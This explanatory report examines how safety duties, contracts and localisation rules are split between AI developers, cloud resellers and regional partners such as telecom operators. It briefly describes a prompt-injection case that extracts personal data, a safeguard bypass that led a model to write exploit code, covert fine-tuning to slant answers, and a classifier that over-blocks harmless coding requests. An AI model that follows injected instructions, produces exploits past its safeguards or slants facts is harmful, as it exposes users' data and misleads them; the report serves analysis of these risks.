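# Dividing safety responsibility between AI model developers and regional deployment partners

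## The companies between a model developer and its users abroad

Large AI models often reach people through companies other than the one that trained them. A model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many tasks. A cloud provider may run the model in its data centres and sell access to it. A telecom operator or a national software firm may buy that access, build the model into a product for its own country and sell the product to businesses, whose customers or staff use it. Each of these companies controls some of what makes the model safe or unsafe to use, and usually none controls all of it.

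A regional partner is any company that resells, integrates or adapts a developer's model for users in a country or region. A reseller is a partner or cloud provider that sells access without changing the model. An integrator builds the model into its own product or a client's.

In a hypothetical case, a telecom operator serves a country whose language makes up a tiny share of the text on the internet. It buys access to a developer's model through a large cloud provider and builds a chatbot that speaks the local language. Subscribers use the chatbot in the operator's app, under the operator's name. The operator also sells the chatbot to a local bank for use on the bank's website. When a bank customer asks whether a text message about a frozen account is genuine, the question passes through the bank, the operator and the cloud provider to a model that its developer may never have tested on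 that country's bank frauds.

The operator localises the chatbot, which means changing the model or its settings to suit a country's language, law or customs. The lightest way to do this is with a system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model before the user writes. These might set the language, list the topics the chatbot should decline and give the national emergency number. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case perhaps thousands of past customer-service conversations. It makes a deeper change than a system prompt because it alters the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

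A content filter is a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. One common method is jailbreaking, which the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as writing prompts designed to bypass a system's safeguards.

### Five arrangements

Deals between developers and partners differ in how much the partner can change and how much the developer can still see.

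The partner has least to do with the model when it bundles a subscription to the developer's own app with a phone plan. Reliance Jio in India gave eligible subscribers 18 months of Google AI Pro, worth ₹35,100, as Baburajan reports in *How Telecom Operators Are Monetizing AI* (2026). In South Korea, all three mobile operators sell plans or packages that include Google's AI subscriptions, according to 서 (2026), in *이통3사 AI 요금제 경쟁…OTT 이어 'AI 번들링' 확대*. The operator sets the price, decides who qualifies and advertises the app. It cannot change the system prompt, the filters or the model, because customers use Google's app and Google runs the system behind it. Google can see the same information about these customers as about any other subscriber. Bharti Airtel's version of the deal, a year of Perplexity Pro for a base of 360 million customers, can involve a third company, because Perplexity's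 app gives access to several models and another firm may have developed the one a customer uses.

When a cloud provider resells a developer's model, the provider runs it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells other companies' models through its Bedrock service. The developer delivers the model, and AWS copies it into accounts that only AWS operates. AWS says the developer cannot access those accounts and so cannot see logs, prompts or answers. AWS chooses which models to list, where to run them and which settings to offer. The customer writes the system prompt and designs the application.

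A developer can still set conditions on the use of a model when it cannot monitor that use itself. AWS's *Data retention* page lists three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, for which Anthropic requires human review. To use them, customers who don't qualify for an exemption must let AWS keep prompts and answers for up to 30 days. AWS reviews the content and does not share it with Anthropic.

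Partners have considerably more control when they integrate models under their own brand. On 19 November 2026 the French operator Orange was due to launch Orange IAs, a service that offers Claude, Gemini, GPT and Mistral inside Orange's app. The basic version is free even to customers of rival operators, Boero writes in *Orange lance une appli gratuite pour utiliser Claude, Gemini, GPT et Mistral* (2026). Grameenphone in Bangladesh sells a similar collection, which customers pay for from their mobile balance, according to Telecompaper's *Grameenphone integrates major AI models into MyGP platform with OneAI launch*. SK Telecom's assistant A Dot, which combines the Korean company's own technology with international models, had 10 million monthly users by January 2026, according to Baburajan.

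An integrator can write the system prompt, choose which model handles each request, add filters and give the model documents to consult. How much the developer sees depends on how the integrator gets access to the model. If the integrator sends requests directly to the developer's API, the developer receives the prompts under the integrator's account. It might notice a burst of fraudulent requests from that account but be unable to tell which of a million subscribers wrote them. If the integrator buys access through a cloud service like Bedrock, the prompts stay with the cloud provider. The hypothetical operator buys access this way, so the developer of its model sees none of its users' conversations.

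In the fourth arrangement, the partner, the developer or both fine-tune the model for a country, as with the Korean operator KT's localised GPT-4o. Besides changing the model's instructions, the partner can now change its trained behaviour, including what it refuses and what it treats as common knowledge. What the developer can see again depends on whose machines run the fine-tuning. A developer that runs it can inspect the training examples and test the result, but may see neither if the partner runs it on a cloud service.

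Finally, a partner can run the weights on its own machines. In August 2025 Orange announced that it would deploy gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two OpenAI models with openly released weights, on infrastructure it could place anywhere in the 26 countries where it operates (Orange, 2025). It planned to fine-tune them for several African languages and to train smaller models to imitate them on particular tasks (distillation). It also intended to give local authorities the customised models free for public services. According to Constantin (2026), by November 2026 Orange's business arm was selling companies a "Protected Mode" in which models from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, LightOn and Alibaba's Qwen run in France in an environment Orange operates. Anthropic's models are available only in the platform's other mode, which relies on outside hosts.

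A partner that has a model's weights can change anything about the model, including the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The developer sees only what the partner chooses to report, and it cannot take the model back. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, warns that after an open release the original developer effectively cannot decommission the systems that others build on the weights. If Orange gives a fine-tuned model to a town council, OpenAI may not know that the council's chatbot exists.

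One operator can use several of these arrangements at once. KT bundles Google AI Plus with a phone plan, as Telecompaper reports in *KT adds Google AI subscription and insurance benefits to mobile plan*, and also has its own version of GPT-4o. Saying who is responsible for safety therefore requires naming the product as well as the company.

### Shared responsibility, from cloud security to AI

Cloud companies faced an earlier form of this problem. A business that rents computing power depends on security work by both the cloud provider and its own staff, and after a breach each can blame the other. The industry adopted the shared responsibility model in response. AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model* assigns security "of" the cloud to AWS and security "in" the cloud to the customer.

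The division of responsibility between AWS and its customers depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server must update the server's operating system, configure its firewall and maintain the applications on it. For the storage service, AWS handles the operating system, and the customer manages its own data, encryption options and access permissions. Both share some duties, such as patching, where AWS patches its infrastructure and customers patch their own operating systems and applications.

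The cloud industry has names for the main ways of dividing responsibility between provider and customer. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines; with platform as a service, it builds on tools the provider manages; and with software as a service, it uses a finished application. According to Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud*, a company that keeps everything in its own data centre owns the whole stack. Orange comes close to this when it runs gpt-oss on its own servers.

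Microsoft has extended the shared responsibility model to AI by dividing it into three layers, which are the platform that runs the AI model, the application that calls it, and how people use the application. It wants a safety system at the platform layer to screen inputs and outputs, and another at the application layer to inspect what the application sends to the AI model. It adds that the categories of harmful content will probably vary by locale and other factors. This matters to a company operating a service abroad, but Microsoft doesn't say who should supply the local categories.

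The professional association ISACA compares the developer to a car manufacturer, the platform in the middle to a dealership or rental company, and the user to the driver. The platform must keep to the developer's terms and pass them on to its own customers. The comparison fits resale well but fits fine-tuning badly, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas dealers do not normally rebuild a car's engine.

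The most detailed version is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project under the standards body OASIS, whose board approved the framework on 26 May 2026. The framework has five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. The first includes the rules of regulated industries such as banking, and the last covers the model's supply chain, including its training data. CoSAI distributes eight roles across these layers. The roles are not legal categories, and the EU's AI Act divides companies differently, using categories that include providers and deployers. The last column of the table applies CoSAI's roles to the hypothetical operator's chatbot.

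| CoSAI's role | Main duties | Who holds it in the hypothetical chain |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train and test the model, document its limits, disclose vulnerabilities | The model developer |
| AI platform provider | Secure the infrastructure, supply access controls and encryption, notify customers of incidents | The cloud provider |
| AI model serving | Run the model securely, check inputs and outputs as it runs | The cloud provider |
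| Agentic platform and framework provider | Supply the software through which a model plans and uses tools, with safety controls on the tools | Nobody, until the chatbot can act, for example by changing a phone plan |
| Application developer | Build application-level controls, validate inputs, filter outputs, manage user access | The operator |
| Data provider | Check the quality, origin and privacy of data | The operator and the bank, each for its own records |
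| AI system governance | Set the rules and the acceptable risk, plan for incidents | The operator and the bank, each for its own service |
| AI system users | Follow usage policies, report problems | Subscribers and the bank's customers |

None of the eight roles on this list describes a company that, like Jio in the Google bundle, only sells a subscription to someone else's app. The list fits integrators better, although an integrator's role depends on which company it is dealing with. The hypothetical operator is a customer on the cloud provider's managed platform, but it supplies the bank with a finished application. CoSAI makes the customer responsible for the system prompt in the first case and the application developer responsible in the second, so the operator is responsible in both. The model developer is responsible for the safety instructions built into the model in every case.

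CoSAI's central rule is that each component or activity should have exactly one accountable party. "Accountable" here means answering for the result. Another party may be "responsible", which means doing the work, and others may support it. The rule does not give each incident a single culprit. In CoSAI's own example an attacker hides instructions in the text that a chatbot reads, a technique known as prompt injection, and extracts personal data from a connected database. Four parties are accountable:

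- the model provider for the model's susceptibility to the attack
- the platform provider for the isolation that limits the damage
- the application developer for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data
- the organisation that deployed the chatbot for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach

Whether the rule gives a clear answer depends on how finely the parties divide the work. For example, one of CoSAI's tables lists "content filtering and moderation" as a single item, for which the model provider is accountable, the end organisation is responsible, and the application developer has a supporting role. Elsewhere in the same document, output filtering is one of the application developer's duties, and the developer is accountable for "application safety systems".

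Suppose a fraudster asks the hypothetical operator's chatbot for a fake bank message in the local language, and no filter stops it. If filtering counts as one activity, the developer is accountable, although it cannot see the conversation and may employ nobody who reads the language. If the parties separate the model's built-in safeguards from the app's filter, the developer is accountable for the safeguards and the operator for the filter. They could also split the app's filter, with the cloud provider maintaining the classifier and the operator keeping the list of local frauds. All three versions follow the rule, but they don't all make the same company responsible for the missing fraud category. Red-teaming raises the same problem, because CoSAI lists adversarial testing separately for the application, the platform and the model.

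The operator cannot simply look up how to divide safety responsibilities. CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS, for example, had not published a shared responsibility model for AI. CoSAI's document sets no penalty for a party that neglects its share, and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and governance policy.

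## Contracts and usage policies in cloud and telecom resale

Contracts supply the penalties and remedies that CoSAI's framework leaves out. A large operator may negotiate its own contract with a developer, but many partners accept the standard terms that developers and cloud providers publish. Most of the safety rules in those terms come from the developer's usage policy, which lists the uses the developer forbids or restricts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products. That includes customers who reach its Claude models through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and the end users of products that other companies build on Claude.

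If the hypothetical operator's chatbot runs on Claude, Anthropic's usage policy covers the bank's customers, who may never have heard of Anthropic. Whether Anthropic can enforce the policy against those customers depends on the chain of contracts connecting them to Anthropic.

### Who has a contract with whom

If the operator gets Claude through Amazon Bedrock, it has one contract with AWS and another with Anthropic. AWS runs the model and sends the bill, but Anthropic is legally the seller. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* sets out the terms for each developer's models, and a customer that uses Claude on Bedrock agrees to the 18 August 2025 version of Anthropic's commercial terms.

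AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models itself, and the customer accepts each model's licence in addition to AWS's own terms. If the operator switched its chatbot from Claude to Qwen, it would stay on the same cloud service, but the seller would change to AWS.

AWS also offers Anthropic's own developer platform as Claude Platform on AWS. According to the 11 May version of the *Service Terms* (AWS, 2026), the customer again accepts Anthropic's terms, but here AWS passes the content to Anthropic, which processes it outside AWS.

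Further down the chain, the bank has a contract with the operator, and the bank's customers have one with the bank. Neither the bank nor its customers have agreed to anything with Anthropic or AWS to use the chatbot.

### How the rules reach the end user

A contract can make another document part of itself by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Anthropic's terms incorporate its Usage Policy, its Supported Regions Policy and its Service Specific Terms, so the operator accepts all of them at once. The AWS *Service Terms* also require customers who use AI on AWS, including other companies' models, to follow AWS's Responsible AI Policy.

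AWS requires anyone who uses a third-party model to accept that model's terms, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require customers to follow the cloud provider's policies. Anthropic's terms name both Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, so an operator that ran Claude on both clouds would have to follow Anthropic's, Amazon's and Google's rules for the same model. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for either cloud platform and warns that changes to one may materially affect the customer's use of Claude.

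A strict flow-down clause would require the operator to write Anthropic's rules into its contract with the bank. Anthropic's Bedrock terms work less directly. They allow the customer's users to use Claude only in compliance with the policies, and they make the customer responsible for all activity under its account. They do require the customer to warn its users that factual statements in the output may be false and that users should check them before relying on them.

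AWS takes a similar approach. Its *Responsible AI Policy* (AWS, 2025) forbids customers to use its AI services, or let others use them, for purposes such as intentional deception. The *Customer Agreement* holds the customer responsible for whatever happens under its account, including what end users do without permission, unless AWS's own breach caused it. Because the operator is responsible for the bank's breaches, it has good reason to copy the rules into its contract with the bank, though it can largely choose how to word them.

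The chain of contracts is weakest where it reaches the bank's customers. In general, a published policy binds only people who have agreed to it, and these customers have agreed only to the bank's terms. If one of them used the chatbot to write scam messages, Anthropic would have no account to close. It could act against the operator. The operator could then press the bank, and the bank could block the customer, if each had a suitable clause in its own contract.

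### Resale, countries and customer identity

Anthropic lets a customer use Claude to power products for its own customers and end users, but not resell the service unless Anthropic has expressly approved it. The operator's chatbot, with its own system prompt, filters and local documents, looks like a product. Giving the bank a login and letting it send Claude any request would look like resale. An app such as Orange's, where subscribers can pick Claude from a list of models, falls between the two, and the clause contains no test for telling them apart. A partner planning such an app would want Anthropic's approval in writing.

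Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy covers the countries in which it offers its services, and applies to both customers and their users. Anthropic also bars companies that are more than 50% owned by entities from restricted regions, such as China, regardless of where those companies operate, according to Plushcap's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, a summary of an Anthropic announcement. The operator might therefore need to know who owns the bank.

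Anthropic's policy concerns where customers are, not which AWS region hosts the servers. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026, it offered the model in its Northern Virginia and Stockholm regions. An operator in a third country could send requests to Stockholm only if Anthropic supported the operator's own country.

Anthropic can make reasonable requests for information about the operator's use of the service, including to verify the customer's identity, and AWS can ask the operator for material it needs to check compliance. Neither clause obliges the operator to identify every subscriber in advance. A telecom operator often knows who its subscribers are anyway, because many countries require people to register SIM cards, and a bank knows who has logged in. However, Anthropic may never deal with the companies that hold these records.

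### Incidents and claims

Anthropic requires customers to tell it promptly if they believe their account has been compromised, or if the account is under a malicious attack, such as a denial of service, that could harm Anthropic's services. This duty does not apply when the chatbot tells a bank customer that a fraudulent text message is genuine, because no one has compromised or attacked the account. AWS requires customers to help it find the source of a problem with its services when it reasonably suspects that their content or their end users' materials are the cause. The operator could discover that Claude fails to recognize a common local fraud, correct its own system prompt and tell neither company, without breaching either clause. Other partners in the same region would keep using a model with the same weakness.

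An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from a claim. Anthropic promises to defend its customers if someone alleges that their authorised, paid use of Claude, or the resulting output, infringes intellectual property. The customer's promise to Anthropic is broader, covering claims related to inputs from the customer or its users and to use that breaks the usage policy.

Suppose a fraudster uses the operator's chatbot to write a fake bank message, and a pensioner loses her savings to it. If she sues Anthropic, the operator must defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. Anthropic has no duty under the indemnity to defend the operator against the same claim, because it does not involve intellectual property. The operator is excused only to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of the agreement. A safeguard that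 works poorly in the local language falls under these exceptions only if it also breaks the law or the contract.

The operator could instead try to recover its own losses from Anthropic. However, Anthropic supplies Claude "as is", and its terms cap each party's liability at the fees the operator paid over the previous 12 months. They also exclude liability for lost profits and goodwill. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so the operator's promise to indemnify Anthropic is uncapped. An operator outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK must arbitrate any dispute it cannot settle informally in San Francisco, in English. Statutory liability may still apply despite these terms.

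A partner that adapts a model to its country may also lose indemnity cover for claims that would not have arisen without the changes. Anthropic's indemnity does not cover a claim to the extent that it arises from the customer's modifications, or from combining Claude with technology that Anthropic did not provide. AWS indemnifies customers for the output of listed Amazon AI services, with a similar exception for fine-tuning that causes infringement, but Claude is not on the list.

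The table compares the two companies' clauses as they apply to a customer using Claude on Bedrock.

| Clause | AWS's terms | Anthropic's terms on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Rules incorporated | AWS's Responsible AI Policy, plus the terms of the third-party model | Usage Policy, Supported Regions Policy and Service Specific Terms |
| Conduct of end users | Customer answers for activity under its account and must not let others misuse the AI | Users must follow the policies; customer answers for activity under its account |
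| Resale of Claude | Anthropic's terms apply | Only with Anthropic's express approval; customers may build Claude into their own products |
| Countries | AWS chooses the regions where it offers each model | Customer and users must follow the Supported Regions Policy |
| Customer information | Customer supplies material to verify compliance | Customer answers reasonable requests, including about its identity and use |
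| Incidents | Customer helps find the source of suspected problems | Customer reports compromised accounts and malicious attacks |
| Indemnity | Intellectual property claims about output from listed Amazon services, not Claude | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; customer covers claims about inputs and policy breaches |
| Suspension | Usually two business days' notice to deal with prohibited content | Anthropic may suspend all or part of the service if the customer or any user breaks the rules |

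### Suspension and changes to the terms

AWS and Anthropic differ most in how they can suspend a customer. If AWS reasonably believes that a customer's content breaks the law or a material term, it notifies the customer and may ask it to remove the content. After two business days, AWS may remove the content itself, and may suspend services to the extent it cannot do so. AWS can act without warning in some cases, including when content is illegal or threatens its services.

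Anthropic can suspend some or all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that the customer or any of its users is breaking the usage policy. It promises only to make reasonable efforts to give written notice, and accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension. In the hypothetical case, a single fraudster would give Anthropic the right to cut off every subscriber and the bank.

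Anthropic may well prefer to ask the operator to block the fraudster, and it has commercial reasons to do so. It cannot block that person itself because it knows only the operator's account, but the operator can close one subscriber's access without affecting anyone else's. All of the operator's other customers therefore depend on its willingness to act quickly, including the bank, which has no say in how the operator polices its app.

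Anthropic can suspend access for misuse, but also if the law prohibits it from providing the service, if serving the customer would materially raise the cost of the service, or if one of its own suppliers cuts it off.

The developer can also change the rules during the contract. Anthropic may update its terms at any time, and changes take effect 30 days after it posts them or notifies the customer, or immediately if they respond to new laws. Anthropic emails its customers about updates to its commercial terms or policies, but the bank isn't a customer and has to learn of them from the operator. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date of the current usage policy. An operator that signed a three-year contract with the bank in 2025 would now be supplying the service under rules that neither of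 them had seen when they signed.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* stated that the technology behind Claude on Bedrock and Vertex gave Anthropic no access to customers' content there. The current version makes an exception for "Covered Models", which are models that Anthropic designates, and lets Anthropic retain and review data about their use even where it had promised a customer otherwise.

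A partner could avoid this change by staying on older, weaker models. Moving to another cloud would not have helped, because the extra policies on Covered Models apply wherever anyone offers those models, according to AWS (2026), which announced Fable 5.1 for its US government regions in September. A partner that rejects the new terms can end the contract at any time by giving notice, but it then has to rebuild its product on another model.

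### Bundled subscriptions

A bundle shortens the chain of contracts because the subscriber accepts the app company's own terms. The app company can then enforce its rules against one subscriber without cutting off anyone else. The company that promotes the bundle may take almost no responsibility for the app.

The financial app Revolut used a particularly broad version of this disclaimer when it offered some of its customers in Italy two free months of Perplexity Pro between December 2025 and February 2026. Customers copied a code in the Revolut app and activated the subscription on Perplexity's page. Under Revolut's *Perplexity Pro 2 Months Free Trial* terms, use of Perplexity was "entirely at your own risk", and Revolut accepted no liability for any loss arising from it. Only Perplexity's terms governed that use, and Revolut was not a party to the agreement.

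Revolut's support staff still dealt with codes and links that did not work, but sent customers to Perplexity for everything else. Revolut could also change or end the promotion if the offer might harm its goodwill or reputation. Mandatory consumer law in their own country still protected customers. But the terms referred an Italian customer who followed a harmful answer to Perplexity, which might have used another developer's model to produce it.

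The Indian bundles have the same basic structure on a far larger scale. Airtel's Perplexity offer began in July 2025 and Jio's Google offer in October 2025. Revolut's disclaimer does not cover either one. A subscriber's claims against Airtel or Jio depend on that operator's offer terms and on Indian law. Someone who chose a phone plan partly for its AI subscription may expect more from the operator than someone who redeemed a promotional code.

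Jio's chain is the shorter of the two because Google both runs the app and develops the model, so a complaint about a harmful answer clearly goes to Google. With Airtel's offer, the subscriber deals with Perplexity, which may have to raise the problem with a model developer under a contract the subscriber has never seen.

### Operators that build a model into their own services

An operator has less room for such a disclaimer when it puts the model into its own service. *Deutsche Telekom scales OpenAI across its network* (de Looper, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Deutsche Telekom had moved its work with OpenAI from pilot to production in live calls, network automation, customer care and internal tools. A person who contacts customer care is dealing with Deutsche Telekom and has no OpenAI subscription to rely on. On a live call, the other person may be another operator's customer and have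 no contract with Deutsche Telekom either.

The Malaysian operator U Mobile announced a similar partnership in August 2026. It planned to use OpenAI's technology in customer experience, network operations and products for businesses, with AWS providing the cloud infrastructure (de Looper, 2026, *U Mobile partners with OpenAI and AWS for enterprise AI*). If a shop uses an AI product bought from U Mobile to answer customers, a harmful answer could involve OpenAI, AWS, U Mobile and the shop.

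De Looper's summaries of the two deals describe where the operators use AI, but not who is responsible for safety. Such contracts are usually confidential. An outsider who wants to know who tests U Mobile's service in Malay, or how soon Deutsche Telekom must tell OpenAI about a harmful answer, would need to see the contracts or ask the companies.

The difference between the two kinds of deal still matters to users. A bundled app carries its maker's name, and the user accepts its maker's terms. Users of an operator's own service may not know that OpenAI is involved, so they would naturally complain to the operator, which is then the first company that can act.

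### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, partners lost access to two models for a reason unrelated to their conduct. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

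Three days later the US government issued an export control directive, citing national security. It ordered Anthropic to suspend access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, which was late evening in Stockholm and early Saturday morning in Kuala Lumpur.

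The order did not cover Americans, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Vercel, which gives software developers access to many companies' models through a single gateway, also suspended Fable 5 for all its users, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

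Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners, had found the problem behind the order. They had discovered a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that this was too minor to justify a recall. When it tested other models, several weaker ones identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government had given no specific details of its concern in its letter.

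Anthropic's standard terms gave partners little protection. They let Anthropic suspend the service, without liability for a customer's losses, when the law prohibited Anthropic from providing it. That ground clearly applies to a foreign operator, but less clearly to an American company with only American users, since the directive did not prohibit Anthropic from serving that company. Either way, a partner that had promised its own clients uninterrupted service would have had to settle with them under its own contracts.

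Customers lost access to Fable 5 regardless of where the servers were. A European company that had chosen AWS's Stockholm region to keep its data in Europe was cut off along with everyone else. An operator running an open-weight model on its own machines, as Orange planned to do with gpt-oss, would have been harder to cut off, because the developer can't withdraw access to such a model.

Partners also had to find out where they were using the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, since some products switch automatically to the newest model. It also warned that moving to another model might require a new review of customer commitments and data restrictions. The hypothetical operator might have to repeat its local tests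 and ask the bank to approve the change.

TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reports that the UK and the EU lobbied Washington for exemptions, but the Trump administration was reportedly unwilling to restore British access. European and American officials discussed a "trusted partner" scheme, but Washington made no commitment. Indian founders feared that businesses built on foreign models could lose access without warning, according to Open Source For You's *Indian Startups Reassess Foreign AI Dependence After Fable 5*.

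The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms the next day. It promised to restore the model to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible. The Japanese firm Classmethod found it working on Bedrock on 1 July (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026). Mythos 5 came back first for a set of US organisations, which the government had approved on 26 June. At the end of June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including those abroad.

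Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new safety classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests went to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A partner's coding product might therefore have been less useful in July than in early June, even though the partner had changed nothing.

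Government concern about access affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

A future order might do less damage if developers could separate users by nationality. In *Total Recall*, the consultancy Forrester argues that Anthropic could have avoided a complete shutdown if it could have shown that both it and its customers were able to bar everyone except US citizens. Forrester thinks it would be harder still to make the companies that host or resell the model, and their customers, apply the same restriction. Such a system would have kept the model running for American users elsewhere, but the hypothetical operator would still have lost its chatbot because almost all its subscribers are foreign nationals under US law.

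## Who decides what may change in a country's version of a model

A partner with access to a model still has to find out how much of the model it may change. Few developers would object to adding a local emergency number or using a more formal style of address. Requests about content are harder to decide. For example, a government might want a chatbot to leave out material that is illegal in the country, teach the country's school curriculum or repeat the government's position on a disputed border. The developer can refuse, make the change itself or give the partner the tools to make it.

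OpenAI has published rules for such requests. Its OpenAI for Countries initiative works with governments and aims to give them localised systems based on its frontier models. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) explains what the company will and won't let localisation change. The policy builds on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.

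### OpenAI's localisation policy

Some rules, which OpenAI calls red-line principles, apply to every deployment of its models, including those under OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. It will not let anyone use them for manipulation, for "targeted or scaled exclusion", or to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. It also commits to safeguarding people's privacy when they use AI.

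OpenAI makes further promises about products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. It says people should have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information. Localisation may affect the language or tone of an answer, but it cannot change the substance or balance of the facts. If a legal requirement leads OpenAI to omit something, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also identify anything it adds.

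Some countries ban publishing opinion polls just before an election. If ChatGPT followed such a law, it could withhold the latest figures from a user who asked which party was ahead, but it would have to say that it had left out polling data because of election law. It could not describe the race as close when the polls showed a large lead.

A law can still affect the balance of an answer. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) ruled that localisation should never override the Spec's more important principles, except to comply with the law. If a country banned one side of a political argument, ChatGPT might present only the other, with a notice that something was missing. The user would know the answer was incomplete but would have to look for the banned argument elsewhere.

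### When a partner or government runs the product

OpenAI encourages, but does not require, companies that build on its API and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer rules too. Its usage policies still apply to them. OpenAI explains that the consumer rules may not make sense in every case. For example, a school might want a chatbot that argues one side of a debate so that students can practise answering it.

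| Rule | ChatGPT for consumers | A partner's or government's product |
|---|---|---|
| No severe harms, such as terrorism or mass surveillance | Binding | Binding |
| No manipulation, large-scale exclusion or erosion of civic participation | Binding | Binding |
| Protection of privacy | Binding | Binding |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Binding | Encouraged |
| No change to the substance or balance of facts | Binding, with an exception for legal compliance | Encouraged |
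| Notice of what OpenAI or the operator has removed or added | Binding | Encouraged |

The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come from the Spec itself, and nobody can override them. Only OpenAI can issue instructions at the next level, which it calls "system". Instructions from the company that builds on the API rank third, and the user's rank fourth. The lowest level is guidelines, which the model can set aside when the context suggests it should. A partner's system prompt belongs to the third level, despite its name, so it outranks the user's requests but not OpenAI's root and system rules.

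OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) classes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults rather than firm rules, so users and API customers can override them with an explicit instruction. OpenAI argues that requiring an explicit instruction keeps the change transparent. The partner that wrote the instruction knows about the change, but its users typically see only their own conversation. OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own consumer products, but it doesn't make that promise on behalf of its partners.

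Suppose a government asks the hypothetical operator to make its chatbot describe a disputed island as national territory. If the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, one line in the system prompt would be enough, and OpenAI's public rules do not clearly forbid it. A request to discourage opposition supporters from voting would plainly cross a red line. Many requests would fall between these two, such as one for a chatbot that discusses the ruling party at length but declines every question about the opposition. That could count as manipulation, but OpenAI's localisation policy does not define manipulation or name an outside body to interpret the term, so OpenAI would have to decide, if it learned of the instruction.

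Fine-tuning could make the change harder to notice. The operator could train the model on examples that follow the government's position without changing the system prompt. Anyone who checked the prompt would find nothing to explain the answers.

OpenAI gives API customers broad latitude partly because it expects those that restrict their users too much to be "less competitive in an open market". This is plausible for online shops, but a ministry that issues permits has no competitors. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its own consumer products. That option helps a shopper with a phone more than a civil servant whose employer allows only one approved chatbot.

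### The Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version organises its guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and API customers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

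The localisation rules appear to have survived the revision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority fundamentally the same. In the 2025 version, the promises about consumer products were under the same heading as the red lines, so they presumably survived too.

Mowshowitz reports a slight shift in the purpose of the root rules, with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on preventing the exposure of personal information and violations of applicable law. The 2025 version already mentioned violations of law, so the practical effect may be small. But laws differ between countries, and a partner could cite the new wording to support a local restriction.

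OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. A localised model could therefore give a slanted answer that neither OpenAI nor its partner intended.

It is harder to say what other developers would allow. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Explicit rules make it easier for a partner to predict which changes it can make. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy does not cover what a local version may omit. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own AI rulebook in September 2026. It is unclear whether that rulebook limits localisation, or whether Google has an equivalent rule.

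### A student version for Estonia

OpenAI's localisation policy says that in February 2026 the company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporated local curricula and teaching methods. The pilot was part of its work on ChatGPT Edu, the edition for educational institutions.

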